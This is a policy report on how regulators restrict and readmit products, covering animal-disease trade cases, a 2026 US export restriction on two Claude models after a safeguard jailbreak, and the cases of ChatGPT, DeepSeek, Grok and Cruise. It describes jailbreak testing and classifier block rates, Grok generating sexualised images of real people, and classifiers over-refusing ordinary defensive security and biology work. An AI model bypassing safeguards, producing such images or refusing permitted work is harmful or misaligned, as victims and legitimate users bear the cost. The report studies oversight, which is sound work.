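Governments can also be tempted to hide disease. WOAH recognised Argentina as free of foot-and-mouth disease without vaccination in May 2000, and outbreaks began in July. By 9 August the disease had appeared in five provinces, and that day the national veterinary service decided to keep the outbreaks confidential while it gathered more data, because it was worried about the country's export status. This account comes from a chronology in the WTO panel report, which cites the US government's submission and a later report by Argentina's auditors.

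The next day, Argentina told WOAH that it had found the disease in animals that had entered the country illegally. American and WOAH officials visited in September and October. On 29 December the United States let imports of Argentine beef resume, although the epidemic was spreading. Argentina later acknowledged 268 outbreaks in January and February 2001 alone.

On 12 March 2001 Argentina reported an outbreak in Buenos Aires province and suspended its beef exports to the United States. It recorded more than 2,400 outbreaks that year. Secrecy had kept some markets open for a few months, but the epidemic then cut Argentina's total beef exports to about a fifth of their level two years earlier.

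This is strong evidence that concern for exports motivated officials in one case, but it does not show how common such behaviour is. Researchers cannot count the outbreaks that governments hide successfully, and a late report may result from poor surveillance rather than concealment.

### Making honesty cheaper for governments

Recognising zones early reduces what a government loses by reporting an outbreak. Suppose a country exports £100 million of meat a month, and reporting would lead to a four-month national ban, costing £400 million in sales. If the government hid the outbreak, it might have a 50 per cent chance of discovery, followed by an eight-month ban. The expected cost would also be £400 million, so the government would gain nothing by reporting.

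If importers instead restricted only a region that produced a tenth of the exports, reporting would cost £40 million. Reporting would then cost far less than hiding the outbreak, provided that importers refused the same treatment to a government they had caught hiding one. Importers would also have to promise this credibly in advance, because regional limits that they might accept six months later will do little to reassure a government deciding whether to report.

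Regional limits would help much less in a country whose exports depend on one place, such as Botswana with its single EU-approved slaughterhouse. They also do nothing to stop a government from claiming recovery too early. Economists have suggested that exporters should share the cost of an importer's inspections, so that applying too early costs them money. Annex C already allows importers to charge fees, which should not exceed the actual cost of the service, but a poor country might struggle to pay even those.

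No international body fines governments for hiding animal disease. The main penalty is a loss of trust, which leads importers to inspect more and keep bans longer. When the United States defended its treatment of Argentine beef, it cited Argentina's secrecy and said that Uruguay, which regained access to the American market in 2003, had promptly reported its own outbreaks in 2001. The panel still found the difference in treatment unjustified, so an importer cannot use past concealment to justify keeping a ban once the exporter has shown that its products meet the required level of safety.

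## What happened when the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, then let them back within three weeks. Officials had no equivalent of the Terrestrial Code or the SPS Agreement to follow, so they and the company settled the conditions for return while the models were offline.

### Two versions of one model

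Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguard classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos that way in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

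A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would let only those through. It calls this buffer a safety margin. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users.

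Fable 5's safeguards did well, but not perfectly, in tests before the launch. SC Media reported that outside researchers made about 100,000 attempts in a public competition and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent for its Opus 4.8 model. The UK's AI Security Institute had more success. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own report that the institute developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic's report thus showed that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but it was still unclear how much harm they could then do.

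### Withdrawal

On Thursday 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat.

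At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that night.

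Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). He relied on a power in a 2018 export control law that his department had apparently never used. Export control experts questioned whether the power applied, because people who use a model online do not receive a copy of it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the models' weights could count as such technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and he thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as exporting it.

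The restriction poorly matched the fault. A jailbreak works equally well whatever the user's nationality, and Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards, not the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5. Officials may have had a separate reason to include Mythos 5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had already cut off that access without any threat.

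### Return in two stages

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes export controls and Anthropic withdraws both models | 0 |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the remaining controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | 19 |

*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing one unnamed official, that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency judged the first changes insufficient. Anthropic made more, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. The article does not explain what was wrong with the first changes. If this account is accurate,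 the government assessed Anthropic's fixes rather than just waiting for an apology.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. A poultry compartment works on a similar principle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list of approved users included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and found suitable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when Fable 5 returned.

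The restrictions had no minimum waiting period. Wingrove and Metz reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. The whole process took less time than the 28-day wait for avian influenza, and Anthropic spent that time training a new safeguard and convincing officials that it worked.

### What was the evidence that Fable 5 was safe to return?

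Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal information too vague to help an attacker.

A 99 per cent block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The protection therefore also depends on Anthropic noticing repeated attempts, which is partly why the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

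Anthropic's announcement also left out how many attempts the figure was based on. By the formula vets use to plan surveys, a tester would need 299 independent attempts, all of them blocked, to be 95 per cent confident that the true block rate was at least 99 per cent, and more if any got through. Even a very large test of this kind would cover only one technique.

CAISI provided the main independent evidence. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no results from these tests. If that judgment covered the old safeguards too, it does not explain why Fable 5 had to stay offline until it had new ones.

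The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic maintained that the reported technique had only given access to work of that kind. If so, the new classifier made the model less useful to defenders without taking much away from attackers. A regulator that looks only at the block rate would miss this drawback, since a classifier that blocked every request would score 100 per cent.

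### Commitments after the return

Anthropic made four continuing commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Government evaluators can test a model and its safeguards before general release if it significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security.
- **Information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
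- **Research.** It will provide staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also reports a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

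These conditions apply to the developer and its future models, even though the fault was in one version's safeguards. They resemble the yearly checks on a disease-free country but are much vaguer. A country with a containment zone knows that a new case in the wrong place will end the arrangement, but Anthropic cannot tell which changes in circumstances would lead to another restriction.

That uncertainty could discourage honest reporting, as the threat of export bans does in animal health. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but its staff will have a reason to classify borderline cases as not significant. The government could reduce this temptation by stating in advance which findings would require only a repair.

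### Was the restriction justified?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's case the day after the withdrawal. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quoted Sacks as saying that the administration then acted "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have imposed the restriction if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

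A source close to Anthropic disputed this, telling Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says that officials helped test Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release. Both sides agree that the company played down Amazon's finding and kept the model online while officials were asking for its withdrawal, but they disagree about whether the finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

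Anthropic tested that by trying to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also thought Amazon's finding was minor. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and called the government's response "way out of line" with its contents. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

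An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official was worried about what an attacker could do if Fable 5's safeguards failed more completely, whereas Anthropic's comparison shows how much this jailbreak helped an attacker.

The main dispute is therefore whether a small breach makes a large one more likely. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin, where the company expects most breaches to occur. Trying the same technique, and variations on it, on much more dangerous requests would test that explanation. Anthropic also says the technique exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart. No outside evidence contradicts this, but the NSA may have had results it did not publish.

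On the public evidence, the jailbreak was too minor to justify withdrawing both models for more than two weeks. A short pause is easier to defend, because a credible source had warned officials and the company had dismissed the warning. Officials could also have followed something like the BSE rule, leaving Fable 5 in use for a fixed period while CAISI checked whether the technique worked more broadly. The United States had itself argued for proportionate restrictions when it challenged India's poultry ban.

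Politics made the decision harder to trust. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A White House official said the two disputes were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. This doesn't prove a political motive, but if the government had published criteria beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it applied them.

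### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
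| **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability:** how easily attackers can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted researcher has kept it secret | It is already public |

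The total determines a level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further assessment. For any other jailbreak, the assessors may raise the level but cannot lower it. They may raise it, for example, if no repair is possible soon or the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another.

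Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would score zero now that every security scanner detects Log4Shell, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. A restricted model could therefore become eligible to return only because its competitors had caught up. That makes sense if the regulator cares only about the extra danger from one model, but less sense if several developers keep weakening their safeguards because the others have done so.

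If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the reported jailbreak would presumably be CJS-0. Anthropic drew up the scale during and after a dispute in which it had made that same argument, so that rating would not independently support the company. CNAS's proposal is better evidence that the approach is reasonable. It was published on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and it also has four criteria and gives a low rating to capabilities that are already available. Unlike Anthropic, CNAS asks whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or throughout a long task the model carries out by itself. This matters because a model that stays jailbroken for hours could do much more of an attacker's work.

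CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a simple fix to identity checks on users or complete withdrawal of the model. Anthropic's draft has much less on who should score a jailbreak or what should happen afterward. Neither scale is designed for harmful conduct by the model itself, or for a developer that skips its safety tests.

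### How well did the procedure work?

No public rule specified what would lead to a restriction or what Anthropic would have to prove afterwards. Rozenshtein called Lutnick's order a "standardless export letter". Ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute argued that Lutnick had imposed the mandatory licensing that the executive order ruled out, with even less process.

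Lutnick imposed the restriction at the President's direction and later lifted it himself. WOAH divides the equivalent decisions between its Director General and its Scientific Commission. CAISI and the NSA supplied technical advice in the Fable case, but CAISI is part of Lutnick's department. An official who has publicly declared a model dangerous may be reluctant to admit that the restriction was too broad, so a separate body should decide whether the model can return.

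Most of the technical information came from Anthropic, and the public learned the contents of Lutnick's letters mainly from journalists. After the partial return on 26 June, neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz could establish how Anthropic had satisfied the government. Other countries therefore had little evidence on which to base their own decisions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch".

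The procedure was at least quick. The United States lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, whereas it took eleven years to reopen its market to beef from Patagonia. Senior officials gave the case their personal attention, which would be hard if several models were offline at once. Christopher Padilla, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, welcomed the outcome but said the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

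The repair addressed one jailbreak technique but not the model's wider vulnerability to jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them. When the government lifted the controls, it in effect accepted that Fable 5 could return with undiscovered jailbreaks. To find them before attackers do, Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The new classifier could not have justified Fable 5's return without this continuing surveillance.

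### Did the safeguards hold?

When Fable 5 came back, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for it. Anthropic does not appear to have published figures since then on how often people get past the new classifier, so there is no good public measure of how well it has worked.

Anthropic has since relaxed some safeguards. On 7 August it changed its separate biology classifiers, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 now hands about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. This suggests many of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary, but it is not evidence about hacking.

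In its technical report on the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. It also says that the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Anthropic's Opus 5 already could. Anthropic therefore chose to allow some work that its safeguards had treated as too risky in June. This fits its argument that the original finding was minor, and its view that a capability becomes less dangerous to release once other models have it.

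## How do other authorities restrict AI systems and let them back?

Authorities in several countries had restricted AI systems, and let some of them back, before the US government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They mostly relied on laws about privacy, online content or road safety. The table compares five cases. In two of them, the restriction lasted more than a year.

| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Cruise in California, 2023 |
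|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unclear legal basis for using personal data, and weak age checks | Unsatisfactory answers about users' data | Users' prompts sent abroad without consent | Sexualised images of real women and children | A driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise did not tell officials |
| **Legal power** | EU privacy law | EU privacy law | None: DeepSeek paused voluntarily during an inspection | Ministry's powers over online services | State rules on self-driving cars |
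| **Scope** | All use of Italian users' data | All use of Italian users' data | New downloads only | Access from Indonesia | Driverless cars, but not testing with a safety driver |
| **Duration** | 4 weeks | Still in force after a year | 72 days | 22 days | Never lifted |
| **Conditions for return** | A published list with dates | Clarify and correct every problem found | Comply with Korean privacy law | Prevent further misuse | Correct the deficiencies |
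| **Evidence** | Visible changes to the website and sign-up process | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied | A new privacy policy and the inspection's findings | A letter from X | None that led to reinstatement |
| **Who decided on return** | Data protection regulator | Data protection regulator | DeepSeek | Communications ministry | Department of Motor Vehicles |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, announced that OpenAI must temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. DataGuidance's *Italy* reports that the Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

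Less than two weeks later, Garante's *ChatGPT* set out what the company had to do and by when:

- **By 30 April:** explain how ChatGPT uses personal data, give a valid legal basis for training on it, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data or have false information about them corrected.
- **By 15 May:** run a public information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.
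- **By 31 May:** submit a plan for verifying users' ages.
- **By 30 September:** have a system that keeps out children under 13, and older children without their parents' consent.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Chan, 2023). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) describes some of the changes, including a new page about the personal data OpenAI uses for training. Officials could check most of them by opening the website and signing up. The Garante's list did not require any test of the model's behaviour. Even for false statements about people, the Garante let OpenAI delete the data if correcting it proved technically impossible. Such a list would be much harder to write for a model that had deleted a customer's files.

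The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, let ChatGPT back five months before OpenAI's deadline for adding age verification. Until OpenAI added it, a child could get in by lying about their age. Italians got the service back sooner, but the regulator had to keep checking that OpenAI did what it had promised.

The Garante also continued its investigation after letting ChatGPT back. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier practices, and OpenAI appealed, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). If the Garante had decided on a penalty first, Italians would have waited another 20 months for ChatGPT.

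### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. It had removed its app from Italian stores, but people in Italy could still use the website. Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announces an immediate block.

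The block lasts until DeepSeek has clarified and fixed every problem the investigation finds, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. DeepSeek later added a section on European law to its privacy policy and appointed a representative in the EU, but Christakis and Raj found that the block was still in force a year after it began.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had similar complaints. DeepSeek had sent what users typed to a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, another Chinese company, and had no privacy policy in Korean. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads, but existing users could keep using it. A Commission official later stressed that the suspension was voluntary. If DeepSeek accepted the Commission's recommendations and carried them out, it could decide when to resume downloads, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized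 Overseas Transfer of Data*.

This resembles the self-declaration that countries make for avian influenza, but with closer supervision afterwards. Any recommendation DeepSeek accepted within ten days would count as an order. DeepSeek had to report its progress within 60 days, and the Commission planned to check at least twice.

DeepSeek had fixed several problems during the inspection, so it could resume downloads on 28 April, five days after the Commission's decision. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek had accepted only some of the recommendations, whereas Christakis and Raj say it accepted all of them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November, seven months after downloads resumed.

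Accounts also differ on when DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to ByteDance's platform. The Asia Business Daily gives 10 March, the date DeepSeek reported to the Commission, while Christakis and Raj give 10 April. If the Commission had imposed a waiting period that began when the transfers stopped, it would have needed its own evidence of the date.

Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea than in Italy partly because the Korean regulator had a record of tough enforcement. DeepSeek also had little need of the Italian market, as its worldwide downloads rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. When Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app in Germany, neither company blocked it.

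A country that loses its disease-free status nearly always wants its customers back, but an AI developer may decide that returning to one country is not worth the trouble. The prospect of return then gives the developer no reason to fix anything. A small country would probably have more influence if it coordinated its conditions for return with larger markets.

### Grok in South-East Asia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In December 2025 and January 2026, users generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women with it, according to analyses by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited by Dataconomy. Some images showed real people who had not consented, and some showed children.

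Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Malaysia acted at almost the same time (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*), and the Philippines followed. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their bans on 23 January. Indonesia let Grok resume on 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

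The three governments were dealing with the same company and the same fault, but they described their reasons for lifting the bans differently:

- Malaysia said it had confirmed that the company had put extra safeguards in place, according to Marketing-Interactive.
- The Philippines lifted its ban after xAI took corrective measures, according to Darang (2026), in *Philippines lifts ban on xAI's Grok after corrective actions*.
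- Indonesia acted after X described its measures in a letter to the communications minister, according to a Bloomberg report carried in China Daily's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk's Grok to resume service after ban* (2026).

None of the governments appears to have published test results showing how often Grok still produced such images. A bare assurance that a company has taken measures is weak evidence when so many people are trying to misuse a product. If each of the 1.8 million images had come from a separate request, a filter that blocked 99 per cent of those requests would still have let through 18,000.

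Indonesia made Grok's return conditional, with officials saying they would continuously verify the safeguards and could reimpose the ban if they found further violations. Malaysia's regulator also promised close monitoring, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Monitoring makes more sense for Grok than for a model that could help with a biological attack, because officials can reimpose a ban after a few bad images but can't undo an epidemic.

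### Cruise, which never returned

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency workers, and one collided with a fire engine. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It thought both too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

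On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath.

Cruise met officials the next day and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service.

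The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. New software might have stopped the cars from pulling over with somebody underneath, but it would not have been evidence that Cruise would be honest about the next accident.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that a suspension has no set length. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, but the suspension order did not specify what evidence would be enough. The reinstatement form enclosed with the order had spaces for a name, a signature and a date.

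The DMV let Cruise continue testing with a safety driver during the suspension, so the company could still collect evidence on real roads at less risk to the public. A completely withdrawn AI model would produce no such evidence. Cruise nevertheless never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in late 2024. It is unclear whether the DMV's standard was too demanding or General Motors lost patience.

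The DMV's only other action of this kind ended differently. In October 2021 a test car run by Pony.AI hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The federal road safety agency traced the crash to small rounding errors that caused the driving software to shut down. Pony.AI recalled only three vehicles, and the agency accepted its repair. By late 2022 the DMV had let the company drive again, with a safety driver. The DMV also suspended Pony.AI a second time, over a problem with its test drivers, before reinstating it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but investigators could explain Pony.AI's fault and inspect its repair.

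### California's present rules for self-driving cars

The California DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026 in its *Order to Adopt*. It can now impose partial restrictions, such as reducing the number of cars, limiting the area, roads, weather or hours in which they operate, or requiring a safety driver. In August 2023, it had to negotiate similar restrictions with Cruise.

A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the restriction, so it can't keep the restriction in place for an unrelated reason. The DMV still has a lot of discretion over what satisfies it.

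The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice of a restriction or suspension. It can act immediately if a company's cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information. The company then has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own decision.

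The rules set no deadline for the DMV to decide whether to lift a restriction, and no number of test miles that a company must complete first. For new permits, the DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its application is incomplete, and most applicants must first complete 50,000 miles of testing on public roads. A fixed mileage might not suit every fault, but the DMV could set the amount of testing when it imposes a restriction. The long dispute over Patagonian beef shows why a deadline for the regulator matters too.

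### What other AI laws provide on return

California's self-driving rules are unusual in having an explicit test for returning a system to service. Broader laws on AI models concentrate on removal, disclosure or penalties.

| Law or policy | Test for return | Deadline for deciding on return | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving rules | The company has addressed the deficiencies | None | Hearing within the DMV |
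| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None, apart from the ordinary requirements | None | Hearing, then national courts |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None, though binding commitments can end a case | None | EU courts |
| US executive order and export controls | None published | None published | Very limited for export controls |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced AI | None | None | Courts, for disputes over penalties |

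### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. Under Article 20, a company that discovers its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act covers systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national authority finds that such a system breaks the Act, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to act, the authority restricts the system itself and informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If any of them objects, the Commission normally has six months to decide whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every member state has to act against the system.

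This would prevent one country from blocking a system while its neighbour allows it. But the Act provides no matching procedure for lifting the restriction everywhere. A company can repair its system and show that it meets the ordinary requirements. A substantial change would also require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before sale. For most high-risk uses, the company carries out that assessment itself, so a system could return to the market based largely on the judgement of the company that built the faulty version.

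Under the EU's general rules on product safety, an authority must give its reasons for a decision and explain how to challenge it. It must usually allow the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

Much of this does not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says it postponed the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the obligations now start on 2 August 2028.

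The amendments also added two prohibitions on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These took effect on 2 December 2026, so European authorities would have a specific ban to enforce if another system behaved as Grok did.

The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the amendments expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

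Before using that power, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is the closest the Act comes to a re-admission decision. The procedure is meant to avoid a restriction, but the Commission could plausibly ask for similar commitments before lifting one. It would have to decide for itself what evidence to require.

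### US federal policy

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under a new federal framework, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework gives the government up to 30 days' access to such models for testing before release. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a withdrawn model may return.

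Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes federal policy since then as a licensing system in practice. The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did. A developer that expects export controls if it refuses such a request has little choice. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had warned in June that the restriction on Fable 5 might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

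The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. The framework may contain a test for letting a system return, but developers who have not seen it cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently.

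A developer would also find it hard to challenge a restriction. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to federal agencies. A developer can generally appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, which imposed the restriction. It could still sue on constitutional grounds, but the case might take longer than the model's commercial life.

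### State laws and deadlines for reporting incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

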